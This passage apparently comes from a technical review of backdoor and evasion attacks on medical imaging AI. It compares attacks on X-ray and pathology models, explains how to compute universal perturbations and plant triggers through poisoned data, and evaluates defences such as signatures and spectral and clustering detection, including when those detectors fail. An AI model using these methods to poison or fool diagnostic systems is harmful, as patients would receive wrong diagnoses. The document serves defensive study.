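In *BAPLe++*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues tested whether a backdoored prompt still works if a hospital uses it with a different foundation model from the one the attacker used. They transferred the prompt and the noise unchanged, in both directions, between MedCLIP and BioMedCLIP on three X-ray datasets and between the pathology models PLIP and QuiltNet on three sets of tissue images.

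The backdoor accuracy difference measures how much attack strength is lost when a backdoor is transferred. If an attack built on the hospital's own model succeeds 99% of the time and a transferred one succeeds 92% of the time, the difference is 0.07. A second measure compares clean accuracy in the same way. A transferred backdoor is both effective and inconspicuous only if both differences are small.

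The success rate of attacks built on MedCLIP fell by less than 0.1 when they were moved to BioMedCLIP. Attacks built directly on BioMedCLIP succeed almost every time, so the transferred ones must have succeeded about 90% of the time or more. Attacks moved from BioMedCLIP to MedCLIP became much weaker. The results with the plain patch suggest that this is because BioMedCLIP reacts strongly to a patch in the corner, which the transferred trigger contains, whereas an attack on MedCLIP depends more on noise fitted to that model.

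The attack transferred about equally well in both directions between the two pathology models. It transferred worst on the colon slides and best on DigestPath, a set of digestive-tract images, where its success rate barely fell. However, the transferred prompt also substantially reduced clean accuracy on DigestPath, so the hospital might reject it after an ordinary accuracy test. The high success rate may also overstate how well the backdoor transferred, because a badly fitting prompt that assigned most images to the target class, with or without the trigger, would also produce a high success rate and low clean accuracy.

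### Repairing the prompt

Khan and colleagues also propose a repair called DePLe, for a hospital that has a suspect prompt and a small set of clean labelled images. The hospital trains a new prompt u and keeps the suspect one, u′, as a reference. If gᵢ(u) is the text encoder's output for diagnosis i, scaled to length 1, and there are K diagnoses, DePLe minimises

L_clean(u) − (1/K) Σᵢ ‖gᵢ(u) − gᵢ(u′)‖².

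The first term rewards correct diagnoses on the clean images. The second rewards distance from the suspect prompt. The attacker set that prompt's text features so that triggered images would match the target class. The table shows the results for BAPLe prompts. The success rates exclude images that already belong to the target class, so they need no correction like the one for COVID-Net.

| Model and dataset | Clean accuracy, backdoored | Success, backdoored | Clean accuracy, repaired | Success, repaired |
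|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP, COVID | 81.3% | 99.6% | 83.3% | 5.1% |
| MedCLIP, RSNA18 | 61.0% | 99.5% | 68.0% | 33.4% |
| MedCLIP, MIMIC | 47.2% | 99.1% | 50.5% | 19.2% |
| BioMedCLIP, COVID | 84.1% | 100% | 83.4% | 54.4% |
| BioMedCLIP, RSNA18 | 63.6% | 99.9% | 57.7% | 30.8% |
| BioMedCLIP, MIMIC | 36.8% | 99.6% | 35.9% | 42.5% |
| PLIP, colon slides | 87.8% | 98.2% | 94.3% | 21.2% |
| PLIP, PanNuke | 83.4% | 96.4% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
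| PLIP, DigestPath | 90.2% | 96.8% | 90.7% | 36.9% |
| QuiltNet, colon slides | 89.3% | 95.5% | 96.2% | 66.6% |
| QuiltNet, PanNuke | 81.0% | 90.5% | 86.9% | 51.6% |
| QuiltNet, DigestPath | 90.3% | 82.0% | 90.5% | 66.4% |

The repair reduced attack success in every case and raised clean accuracy in nine of the twelve, but it nearly removed the backdoor only for MedCLIP on the COVID dataset. Some of the remaining "successes" are ordinary mistakes that fall in the target class by chance. BioMedCLIP, for example, still misclassifies 64% of clean MIMIC images after the repair. Such mistakes cannot explain QuiltNet's result on the colon slides, where the repaired prompt classifies 96% of clean images correctly and the trigger still works two times out of three.

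The noise itself is a likely cause, because the attacker fitted it to the frozen image encoder, which the repair does not change. The noise may therefore push images toward the target class whatever prompt the hospital uses. To the extent that it does, BAPLe is an evasion attack as well as a backdoor. Giving triggered images to a model whose prompt the hospital had trained from scratch on clean data would test this. Khan and colleagues trained prompts without the reference to the suspect one and found that the gain in clean accuracy disappeared, but they do not report how often the trigger worked with those prompts.

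## Evasion and backdoor attacks compared

An evasion attack and a backdoor attack can produce the same wrong diagnosis on the same X-ray, but they require different access at different times. Universal perturbations have their own column in the table because they resemble backdoor triggers in several ways.

| | Evasion attack on one image | Universal perturbation | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the attacker acts | When the clinic uses the model | When the clinic uses the model, after preparing the pattern | Before or during training, and again when the clinic uses the model |
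| What the attacker changes | One patient's image | Each attacked image, always in the same way | The model (through its data, code or parameters) and each attacked image |
| Access needed | The image file, and the model or a substitute for it | The image files, the model or a substitute, and a set of similar images | Part of the training, and a way to put the trigger on the image |
| Computation per image | From one gradient to hundreds | None once the pattern exists | Usually none beyond adding the trigger |
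| Does one pattern work on every image? | No | On most images, for the model it was made for | On nearly every image, for any model that learned the backdoor |
| How long the weakness lasts | Through ordinary retraining, though old altered files may stop working | Through ordinary retraining, though the old pattern may stop working | As long as the affected parameters or poisoned data stay in use |
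| What repairs it | Adversarial training, in part | Adversarial training, in part | Training a new model from scratch on clean data |

The two bottom rows differ because an evasion attack uses a weakness that nobody has to plant. If a vendor updates its classifier, an old adversarial example may stop working, but the attacker can compute a new one for the updated model. Training from scratch on clean data removes a backdoor but leaves the classifier as vulnerable to FGSM and PGD as any other honestly trained model. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) summarises several earlier experiments as showing that models made robust to some evasion attacks can become more vulnerable to backdoors.

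### A technician and an annotator

Suppose a technician can edit one patient's X-ray on its way to the AI server but has no access to the training data. With the model or a good surrogate, the technician can carry out an evasion attack alone. The technician cannot plant a backdoor, because the classifier is already trained. If someone else had planted one and told the technician that the trigger was a white square in the corner, the technician could activate it by pasting in the square, without using gradients.

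An annotator can alter images and labels in the training archive but never handles the scans of the patients whom the finished classifier will diagnose. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) assumes almost exactly this attacker, a malicious data curator or crowd worker who can change some training samples and labels but not the training process or the final model. The annotator can plant a backdoor by stamping a trigger on pneumonia X-rays and relabeling them, without knowing what kind of network the developer will use. The annotator cannot carry out an evasion attack, because that requires altering a patient's scan.

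The annotator can therefore plant a backdoor but has no way to trigger it by putting the stamp on a chosen patient's scan. An accomplice such as the technician could add the stamp, or a patient could wear a physical trigger. The annotator could also use a mark that some scanners add automatically, but then the annotator could not choose which patients get the wrong diagnosis, and the errors might show up in an accuracy test. Using feature collision to aim poisoned data at one patient would not help either, because that method requires a copy of the patient's scan.

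One person can have access to both the training data and the images the classifier later receives. For example, a dermatologist who contributes photographs to a training set and later submits insurance claims could plant the trigger in those photographs and then use it in the claims.

### How to build a universal perturbation

The difference in access is harder to see with a universal perturbation because this evasion attack, like a backdoor, uses one fixed pattern and needs no computation for each new image. It can also target a chosen diagnosis. *CUBA* (2025), a paper on backdoors that cause assorted errors instead of steering images to a single target class, notes that triggers can take more forms, including physical patterns and meaningful features of a scene, whereas a universal perturbation is usually added to the pixel values.

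The attacker needs the model's gradients and a set of images similar to those it will classify. The procedure that Hirano and colleagues used in their COVID-Net study accumulates many small FGSM steps:

1. Start with an empty pattern, ρ = 0, and set a limit ξ on its norm.
2. Pick an image x at random. If adding ρ already changes the model's diagnosis, C(x), go on to the next image.
3. Otherwise, take an FGSM step from the altered image, ρ̂ = ε·sign(∇ₓL(x + ρ, C(x))).
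4. If x + ρ + ρ̂ gets a different diagnosis, replace ρ with ρ + ρ̂ and shrink the result to the limit ξ if necessary.
5. Go through the whole image set in this way up to 15 times.

For a chosen target class, the attacker takes steps that lower the loss for that class and keeps only those that produce the target diagnosis. The original algorithm used DeepFool steps. Hirano and colleagues replaced them with FGSM steps because DeepFool takes more computation and cannot aim at a particular diagnosis.

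The linear X-ray classifier described earlier shows why a single pattern can work on many images. Its pixel gradient has the same direction for every pneumonia X-ray, so FGSM produces the same change, −ε·sign(w), for all of them. With ε = 1/255, this pattern lowers every score by 0.90 and changes the diagnosis of every pneumonia X-ray that scored between 0 and 0.90. It also lowers the scores of healthy X-rays, so the classifier still labels them healthy. Because a fixed pattern shifts all of a linear classifier's scores in the same direction, it can change at most half of the diagnoses on a test set with equal numbers of both classes.

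### Seven networks and three medical tasks

In *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification* (2021), Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto fine-tuned seven ImageNet networks on each of three tasks: sorting skin lesions into seven diagnoses, cross-sectional retinal scans into four, and chest X-rays into pneumonia or normal. They limited the norm of each pattern they added to the images to a percentage of the average image's norm. For patterns limited in the Euclidean norm, the table gives the fooling rate, which is the share of test images whose diagnosis changed with the pattern added.

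| Network | Skin (4%) | Retina (6%) | Chest X-ray (4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 92.2% | 70.2% | 81.7% |
| VGG16 | 87.6% | 72.4% | 49.8% |
| VGG19 | 89.2% | 72.8% | 49.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 91.9% | 71.2% | 72.6% |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 94.5% | 69.6% | 78.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 93.8% | 68.8% | 69.8% |
| DenseNet-169 | 93.8% | 50.3% | 67.6% |
| *Random pattern of the same size, highest result* | 16.7% | 1.4% | 7.2% |

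Most rates lie between about 70% and 90%, but on chest X-rays the two VGG networks had rates close to 50% and behaved just as a linear classifier would. The pattern made VGG16 classify most X-rays as pneumonia and VGG19 classify most of them as normal, so about half of the diagnoses changed. For rates well above 50% on the same balanced test set, the pattern must push some X-rays toward pneumonia and others toward normal. This is possible only because a deep network reacts differently to the same change on different images.

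Pushing every image toward one diagnosis is easier. With patterns of only 2% of the image norm, 92% to 98% of X-rays got the target diagnosis, for either of the two possible targets. Half of the test images already belonged to the target class, so even if all of those kept their diagnosis, the pattern moved at least 84% of the others. Results varied more on skin images and retinal scans. With melanoma as the target, the attack succeeded on more than 90% of skin images with five of the networks but on only 40% with VGG16. With "normal" as the target, it succeeded on only 32% to 42% of retinal scans with four networks, against a baseline of about 25%.

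A pattern that has to work on every image must be larger than one made for a single image. Under the maximum norm, 4% of the average X-ray's norm is about 10 grey levels out of 255. Ma and colleagues needed a change of only one grey level to reduce a chest X-ray classifier's accuracy to 0% with PGD. Hirano and colleagues describe their patterns as almost imperceptible and show examples. However, in Bortsova and colleagues' study, the lead authors could notice changes of more than about 2.5 levels, so a careful reader might spot some of these patterns.

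In these medical tests, the patterns worked across images but were specific to one network design. When the researchers made non-targeted patterns for Inception V3 and tried them on the other six designs, the average fooling rate was about 45% on skin images, 10% on X-rays and 2% on retinal scans. Targeted patterns had no effect beyond the baseline. The study that introduced universal perturbations found that they transferred between networks trained on ImageNet. Hirano and colleagues suggest that the smaller number of classes and the grey images in medicine may explain the difference.

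### COVID-Net under both attacks

Both attacks have been tried on COVID-Net, so they can be compared fairly directly. In the study by Hirano and colleagues, two versions of the network trained without a backdoor classified 93% and 94% of 231 test X-rays correctly. Adding non-targeted patterns with 2% of the average image norm raised the error rate to between 85.7% and 87.4%, and nearly all the attacked images were classified as COVID-19. A model that called every image COVID-19 would be wrong on the 200 images of other classes, or 86.6% of the test set, so the non-targeted attack in effect had a target. The researchers suspect that this happened because COVID-19 images were rare in the training data and the developers had given them extra weight in the loss, which may have made that diagnosis especially sensitive to small changes.

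Targeted patterns of the same size succeeded on 94% to 100% of the test images, compared with 99% to 100% for the backdoored versions of COVID-Net before fine-tuning. Even at 94%, with "normal" as the target, at least 117 of the 131 images from the other two classes were classified as normal. The test sets differed, but the success rates are too similar to identify the attack from them alone.

The universal perturbation required the model's published parameters and a large set of X-rays, and it changed pixels all over the image by up to about five grey levels. The backdoor instead required poisoned training images, after which a small white square triggered it in new patients' images. Keeping the model's parameters private would hinder an attacker trying to compute a universal perturbation, but would not affect a backdoor already in the model.

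Further training also affects the two attacks differently. Fine-tuning on clean images weakened the COVID-Net backdoors but left most of them in place. Hirano and colleagues tried to protect the smaller COVID-Net version from universal perturbations by making ten patterns, adding them to half of the training images, fine-tuning the network, and computing a fresh pattern against the result. After five rounds, the error rate under the fresh pattern was 22%, down from 87%, and accuracy on clean images was still about 90%. The same method worked less consistently in the 2021 study. The fooling rate for Inception V3 fell from 70% to 13% on retinal scans but only from 92% to 82% on skin images. On X-rays it fell from 82% to 47%, mostly because the new pattern pushed nearly every image toward "normal", which changes about half of the diagnoses in a balanced test set.

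### Would the pattern work on an untouched model?

A fixed pattern that changes most diagnoses could be a backdoor trigger or a universal perturbation. A trigger works only on a model whose training was tampered with, so one way to distinguish them is to test the pattern on a model trained in the same way on clean data. If the attack success rate is s on the suspect model and s₀ on the clean one, then s − s₀ measures how much of the effect is due to the attacker's interference with training.

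The difference is zero for the universal perturbations above, because nobody had tampered with the training of those networks and the suspect model is therefore the same as the untouched model.

Triggers affect backdoored networks much more than clean ones. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) added four kinds of trigger to images and gave them to clean networks. The networks assigned about 10% of the images to the target class on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and about 1% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred, as expected by chance. In a backdoored CIFAR-10 network, a white square trigger produced the target class 97% of the time.

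A shortcut, such as the chest drain, gives the same result on the test as a universal perturbation, because a model trained on the same hospital records without an attacker would also learn the shortcut. The test therefore separates shortcuts from backdoors by cause, not by mechanism. Their mechanisms may differ little, since *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) cites work that attributes backdoors largely to shortcut learning.

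The test's result can depend on which untouched model the investigator uses. A universal perturbation made for Inception V3 would almost always fail on a clean DenseNet for retinal scans, and the investigator might mistake it for a trigger. A pattern that works on an untouched model needs no backdoor, but one that fails could be either a trigger or a perturbation fitted to another model.

Investigators can settle many of these cases with a further experiment, in which they train a network of a different design on the suspect data. A trigger planted through the data should also work on the new network because, according to Goldblum and colleagues, the same trigger can fool any model trained on the poisoned data. A universal perturbation made for the old network would probably fail on the new one. This experiment would not detect a backdoor that the attacker planted directly in the parameters,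 since the training data would then be clean.

An attacker can also combine the two methods. In the AdvDoor attack, the attacker computes a targeted universal perturbation and then uses it as the trigger in poisoned training images. Such a pattern might already fool an untouched model on half of the images, and the poisoned model on nearly all of them. The test would then give a difference of about 50 percentage points, so its result is a matter of degree. The test also requires the investigator to have the pattern and a way to reconstruct the clean data, so it can only classify an attack that someone has already discovered.

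Głuch and colleagues use a formal version of the same idea. A harmless backdoor used as a watermark would not prove ownership if the trigger images also fooled models that others had trained independently. Their definition of a watermark therefore requires "uniqueness", meaning that someone who trains a model from scratch must be able to classify the trigger images with few errors. They contrast watermarks with transferable attacks, which are inputs that look ordinary but fool every model that a defender with given resources could train. Their main theorem states that every classification task allows at least one of three things: a watermark of this kind, a defence against adversarial examples, or a transferable attack. The definitions distinguish backdoors from evasion, but the theorem shows that whether one is possible can depend on the other.

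### Adversarial examples for a backdoored model

A backdoor may also change how evasion attacks affect a model. In *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024) ran non-targeted evasion attacks on backdoored networks, using clean images without the trigger. On a CIFAR-10 network without a backdoor, the misclassified images were spread almost evenly over the other classes, at about 11% each. On a backdoored network, more than 40% of the adversarial examples were classified as the backdoor's target class. They found the same tendency with several triggers, on traffic signs and a selection of ImageNet classes, and with both PGD and Carlini–Wagner attacks. An earlier version, *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2022), gives the same 40% figure.

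The toy pneumonia classifier suggests why. In its score, z = −3 + 6a − vs, let the shadow a and the stamp s vary between 0 and 1, as pixel values do. An unstamped pneumonia X-ray scores 3. In the clean classifier v is 0, so changing s achieves nothing, and an FGSM attacker has to lower a by 0.5 to bring the score to the boundary. In the backdoored classifier v is 6. FGSM now lowers a and raises s together, and a change of 0.25 in each is enough:

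−3 + 6 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 = 0.

The evasion attacker has drawn a faint version of the stamp without knowing it exists, and needed a change only half as large. The technician could benefit from the annotator's work even if the two had never met.

Niu and colleagues offer a similar explanation for deep networks. They speculate that poisoning creates neurons that respond to the trigger, and that an evasion attack tends to activate these neurons because doing so is an easy way to change the answer. They also proved a result for linear classifiers. Let P be the trigger, ℓ the number of poisoned images, K the number of classes and τ the margin by which the classifier separates clean images. Under certain limits on τ and on the size of the perturbation, the share of the perturbation's length that lies along the trigger is at least

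cA / √(c²A² + (A + B)²),

where c = √2 − 1, A = ℓ‖P‖² and B = √2K/(exp(τ) + K). They conclude that the perturbation is very similar to the trigger, but the formula guarantees less than that. However many images the attacker poisons, the bound never exceeds 0.38, which allows an angle of more than 67 degrees between the two. The actual similarity may be greater. In the toy classifier the share is 0.71.

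The researchers also compared features in the network's last convolutional layer. On CIFAR-10, adversarial examples made for a backdoored network were, on average, 0.75 to 0.97 away from triggered images and 1.60 to 2.64 away from adversarial examples made for a clean network. Images that a network assigns to the same class tend to have similar features in its late layers anyway, which weakens this evidence.

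A defense based on this link provides stronger evidence for it. If adversarial examples partly imitate the trigger, training on them with their correct labels should teach the network to ignore it. Fine-tuning on such examples cut the success rate of a BadNets trigger on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 1.1%, while accuracy on clean images stayed at 94%. In *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019), Shan and colleagues had instead used the link to detect evasion attacks. They planted backdoor-like "trapdoors" in a network to attract these attacks and make them detectable.

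### Later tests of the link

Two studies from 2026 looked for the same effect, with mixed results. Abad and colleagues did not find it. When they ran non-targeted PGD on backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, the target class was among the least common wrong answers, accounting for only 1.03% of them with the WaNet trigger. They argue that non-targeted PGD crosses the nearest boundary, and that for most images the region created by the backdoor is farther away than some ordinary wrong class. The toy classifier cannot show this because it has only two classes.

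Differences between the networks may account for part of the disagreement. Abad and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network with the WaNet backdoor responded to its trigger only 60% of the time, compared with 99.5% for Niu and colleagues' version. A weakly learned trigger gives an evasion attack less to exploit. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Abad and colleagues' white-square backdoor worked 97% of the time and also failed to attract adversarial examples.

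Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, found that adversarial examples sometimes fall disproportionately into a backdoor's target class. They ran PGD with ε = 8/255 on 3,200 images for each backdoored transformer. On CIFAR-10, with a tenth of the training images poisoned, 1,203 of the adversarial examples (38%) fell into the target class of the WaNet backdoor. For five other triggers, the share was between 16% and 21%, not far above an even spread. On CIFAR-100, the share was below 8% for six of seven triggers, and other classes received similar shares. For the seventh, BPP, which slightly reduces the number of colour levels, it was 41%.

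Karayalçin and colleagues conclude that the effect is largely confined to datasets with few classes, but one of their own results is an exception. On a dataset with 200 classes, 2,224 of 3,200 adversarial examples (70%) were classified as the target class of a backdoor whose trigger is faint noise that differs from image to image. The type of trigger therefore seems to matter at least as much as the number of classes.

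They also checked whether the adversarial examples used the backdoor. For each layer, they computed the average change that the trigger causes in the network's internal features and compared its direction with that of the change caused by PGD, using cosine similarity (1 means identical directions, 0 means unrelated). In a middle layer of the CIFAR-100 networks, adversarial examples that reached the target class had an average similarity of 0.84 to the BPP trigger and 0.72 to the WaNet trigger, but only 0.08 to a BadNets patch. A plausible reason is that PGD could change each pixel by at most eight grey levels, which is enough to imitate a faint trigger but not a patch that turns a black corner white.

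Evasion attacks can also undo a backdoor's effect. When Karayalçin and colleagues started PGD from triggered images, about 20% to 50% returned to their correct class, and the changes in the late layers opposed the trigger's direction.

Abad and colleagues argue that the link between backdoors and evasion attacks remains after a backdoored network is repaired. They designed an evasion attack that aims at the target class while pushing the features in the trigger's direction. After one repair method had reduced the original triggers' success rates to between 9% and 21% on CIFAR-10, this attack still succeeded 74% to 87% of the time. They take this as evidence that the backdoor was still present and could be activated by an "alternative trigger". However, gradient-based attacks aimed at a chosen class often succeed on clean networks too. Without the same measurement on a network that never had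 a backdoor, it is unclear how much of the attack's success is due to the old backdoor.

None of these experiments used medical images, and in medicine the effect would be harder to recognise. When a classifier has only two diagnoses, every adversarial example lands in the other class, whether or not the model has a backdoor. With more diagnoses, adversarial examples can cluster in a few classes even when the model is clean. Universal perturbations pushed nearly every X-ray toward COVID-19 in a clean COVID-Net, and most skin images toward two of the rarer diagnoses in a clean Inception V3. A hospital that found its classifier's adversarial examples clustering in one class would have to compare the classifier with a clean model before suspecting a backdoor.

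The link means that the technician's and the annotator's attacks are not independent when both target the same model, though it doesn't change what either person can do alone. A backdoor with a faint trigger can make some evasion attacks easier, so a hospital that measures its classifier's resistance to PGD may be partly measuring the effect of poisoned data.

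## Defences against each attack, and where they fail

Developers can defend against evasion by training the classifier to withstand small changes to an image, and hospitals can screen images before classifying them. Neither measure removes a backdoor, and this kind of training can make a backdoor easier to plant. To find a backdoor, a defender must search the training data for poisoned images or the finished model for a trigger. Many hospitals have only the model, so they cannot search the data.

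### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer attacks every training image first and then trains on the result. The parameters θ minimise

Σᵢ max ℓ(f(xᵢ′; θ), yᵢ),

where the maximum covers every altered image xᵢ′ that differs from the original by at most ε at any pixel. PGD finds an approximate maximum. With five PGD steps per image, training takes about six gradient computations for each one that ordinary training needs.

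In the linear X-ray classifier, the worst change within the limit moves the score by ε Σ|wᵢ|. Adversarial training therefore penalises each weight in proportion to its size, and a pixel is worth using only if the disease changes it by more than ε. Suppose pneumonia casts a shadow that brightens some pixels by 0.1, and alters the faint texture of others by 0.002. With ε = 1/255, or about 0.004, an attacker can reverse the texture change completely but can remove only 4% of the shadow, so adversarial training moves weight from the texture to the shadow.

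Accuracy on clean images falls because the texture did help to diagnose them. Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, trained a CIFAR-10 network against changes of up to eight levels out of 255. Its accuracy under PGD rose from 0% to 49%, while its accuracy on clean images fell from 90% to 79%. On ImageNet the gain was smaller (from 0.1% to 18%) and the loss larger (from 72% to 56%). The adversarially trained biomedical models described earlier did better under attack, but they too resist only the kind and size of change used in training.

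### Filters and detectors

A filter is meant to clean an image before classification, for example with a network trained to remove noise. A detector leaves the image unchanged and flags it if the classifier's internal activity looks abnormal. Ma and colleagues reported very accurate detectors of this kind, but did not test them against an attacker who was trying to evade them.

In *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*, Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022) rebuilt five published defences for medical images: two that include detectors, a noise-removing network, a group of classifiers that vote, and a network with an extra protective layer. The defences mostly performed about as well as reported against the attacks in the original papers. Levy and colleagues then designed attacks that took the defence into account as well as the classifier, without making larger changes to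 the images. Every defence failed to some degree, and accuracy fell to 4% or less with three of them. One detector's AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0, which means it rated the altered images as less suspicious than the clean ones.

Two of the five tests replaced the defence's original network, which performed poorly on the available data, so they are weaker evidence about those designs. The general lesson doesn't depend on these two tests: an attacker who has the detector can use its measure of how suspicious an image looks to compute how to make the image look less suspicious. A high detection rate, such as the one in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, is therefore hard to interpret until someone has tested the detector against an attacker who knows about it.

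### Signing the image

Levy and colleagues recommend protecting the file instead. Hospitals have an advantage over makers of self-driving cars, for example, because a medical image stays inside one network from the scanner to the diagnosis. Encrypted connections and regular software updates make it harder for an attacker to reach the image, and a digital signature reveals any change to it.

The scanner computes a hash of the image, a short code that changes if even one pixel does, and encrypts the hash with a private key that no other machine has. The AI server decrypts the hash with the matching public key and compares it with a fresh hash of the image it received. If the two differ, someone has altered the file. DICOM, the standard format for medical images, already has a field for such signatures, and some scanners can produce them.

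A signature doesn't depend on how subtle the change is. FGSM noise of one grey level fails the check as surely as a large white square, and knowing how the check works does not help the attacker. What matters is when the change happens:

| Interference | Does checking the scanner's signature reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Adversarial noise added in the archive | Yes |
| Digital trigger added in the archive | Yes |
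| Ink dot or other object on the patient | No, because the scanner signs an image that contains it |
| Tampering with raw CT or MRI data before reconstruction | No |
| Change made on the AI server after the check | No |
| Trigger stamped on a training image after the scan | Yes, if the developer receives the signed original |
| False label on a training image | No, if the label comes from a later report |
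| Backdoor in a downloaded model | No |

Signatures would stop the technician in the earlier example from activating a backdoor by editing a patient's file, but the backdoor would stay in the model. They would also be hard to use on most existing training sets. Wang, Peng and colleagues shrank the X-rays in ChestX-ray8 before releasing them, and even harmless resizing invalidates a signature, just as adding a trigger does. A hospital would have to check each signature before resizing the image or removing the patient's name from the file. A malicious hospital in a shared project could still sign its own poisoned images.

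### Searching the training data

A developer who has the training set can look for poisoned images by comparing the network's internal activations for images with the same label. A healthy X-ray and a stamped pneumonia X-ray may both be labelled "healthy", but the network classifies the first by its clear lungs and the second by its stamp, so the two produce different activations.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turn this into a score. The developer trains a network on the suspect data, takes all the images with one label, and records each image's activations in a late layer as a vector aᵢ. Let ā be the average of these vectors and v the direction in which they vary most (the top singular vector of the centred data). The score is

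τᵢ = ((aᵢ − ā)·v)².

The developer removes the images with the highest scores, usually 1.5 times the largest number that might be poisoned, and trains a new network on the rest.

The score works because a small group shifts the average only slightly toward itself. Suppose a share p of the class is poisoned, and the poisoned and genuine images form two tight groups a distance d apart. If d is large, v points from one group to the other. The average lies pd from the genuine group and (1 − p)d from the poisoned one, so genuine images score p²d² and poisoned images score (1 − p)²d². At p = 0.05, a poisoned image scores 361 times as high as a genuine one. As p approaches one half, the two scores become equal.

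The proof by Tran and colleagues assumes that less than half of the class is poisoned. It also requires the squared distance between the poisoned and clean groups to be at least 6σ²/p, where σ² limits the spread within each group and p is the poisoned fraction of the class, so a very small poisoned group has to stand out more. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned images were enough to plant a backdoor that worked about 90% of the time. After they removed the suspected images and retrained the network, it usually put triggered images in the target class at a rate within one percentage point of a clean network's.

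Activation clustering, described in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, sorts the same activations into groups. The developer condenses each vector to a few numbers and uses k-means, a standard algorithm, to divide the class into two groups. In the paper's experiments, more than 99% of the poisoned images ended up in a different group from the genuine ones. K-means returns two groups even for a clean class, but clean classes tended to split into roughly equal halves, so a much smaller group is a warning sign.

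### A test on chest X-rays

Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, tested both methods on PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays, and on CIFAR-10. The attacker put a white 3 × 3 square near the corner of some training images and relabelled them as the target class. For the X-rays this class was "normal", so the backdoor was meant to make the network classify pneumonia as normal. Tamang trained a small network five times at each poisoning rate. The clustering method flagged the smaller cluster in a class only if it contained at most 35% of that class's images.

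| Dataset and poisoning rate | Attack success rate | Poisoned share of target class | Poisoned images found by clustering | AUROC of spectral score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PneumoniaMNIST, 1% | 98.9% | 3.7% | 99.6% | 0.986 |
| PneumoniaMNIST, 5% | 99.9% | 16.2% | 99.8% | 0.940 |
| PneumoniaMNIST, 10% | 100% | 28.0% | 99.5% | 0.894 |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 91.7% | 9.1% | 91.6% | 0.934 |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 96.5% | 33.3% | 96.0% | 0.811 |
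| CIFAR-10, 10% | 97.2% | 50.0% | 0% | 0.545 |

Clustering found nearly every poisoned X-ray but none of the poisoned photographs at the highest poisoning rate, where the backdoor worked almost every time. The likely reason is that the method flags a group only if it makes up less than 35% of its class. Each class in CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the attacker relabels 5,000 images from the other nine classes, so half of the target class is poisoned. Even if k-means separates the poisoned images from the genuine ones perfectly, each group makes up 50% of the class, and the method flags neither. On PneumoniaMNIST, 471 poisoned images join 1,214 genuine ones and make up 28% of the class, which is under the limit.

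Tamang confirmed that the method flagged no images in any of the five runs, but did not check whether the two groups matched the poisoned and genuine images. The 5% result on CIFAR-10 supports the explanation, because the poisoned share there was 33.3%, just below the limit, and clustering still found 96% of the poisoned images.

If q is the target class's original share of the dataset and p is the poisoning rate, the poisoned share of the class is p/(p + q). This passes 35% once p exceeds about 0.54q, which is 5.4% for CIFAR-10 and 13.9% for PneumoniaMNIST. The better result on X-rays therefore comes from the size of the target class. A rare diagnosis would be much harder to defend. Only 1,062 images in ChestX-ray8 are labelled "pneumonia", so about 570 poisoned images, or 0.5% of the dataset, would be enough to pass the limit. Raising the limit would not help much, because clean classes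 also split into groups of similar size.

Tamang does not explain why the spectral score fails, but the failure follows from the two-group sum above. When the poisoned share is one half, poisoned and genuine images lie equally far from the average, so their scores are the same and the ranking is close to random.

The score on the X-rays fell less, from 0.986 to 0.894, and for a different reason. Tamang ranked each image within its own class, so the most unusual images in the clean class also received high ranks and counted as errors. Even a detector that ranked every poisoned X-ray above every genuine one in the target class would have scored only 0.986, 0.941 and 0.900 at the three rates, so the spectral method was almost perfect within that class. The same calculation for CIFAR-10 gives maximum scores of 0.959, 0.851 and 0.778, and only the last CIFAR-10 result is far below its maximum.

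Two checks don't depend on the poisoned group being small. The developer can train a new network without the suspect group and see how it classifies those images, as the activation-clustering paper also proposes. A network trained without stamped images would classify a stamped pneumonia X-ray as pneumonia, which conflicts with the X-ray's label. The developer can also count the labels, which takes less computation. At a poisoning rate of 10%, one class in CIFAR-10 has 10,000 images and the others have about 4,400 each. Anyone who knew that the classes should be equal in size would notice the difference.

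Clustering also produced false alarms. In two of the five runs on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, it flagged at least 3% of the images, about 1,500 in one run and 1,700 in the other. It flagged none of the clean X-rays. Tamang combined the two methods into one score, which ranked poisoned X-rays better than the spectral score alone, but all three failed on CIFAR-10 at 10%.

This is the only well-known test from 2025 or 2026 of a method that searches for poisoned data in medical images, and it was an easy one. The X-rays were 28 × 28 pixels, so the square covered 1.1% of each image. It would cover 0.02% of a 224 × 224 image. Tamang did not try a frequency trigger such as FIBA or any attack designed to avoid detection.

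Poisoned images with correct labels are harder to find. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on sets of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, with the class to search given in advance. The method found none of the poisoned images for most pairs of classes, and almost half in the best case.

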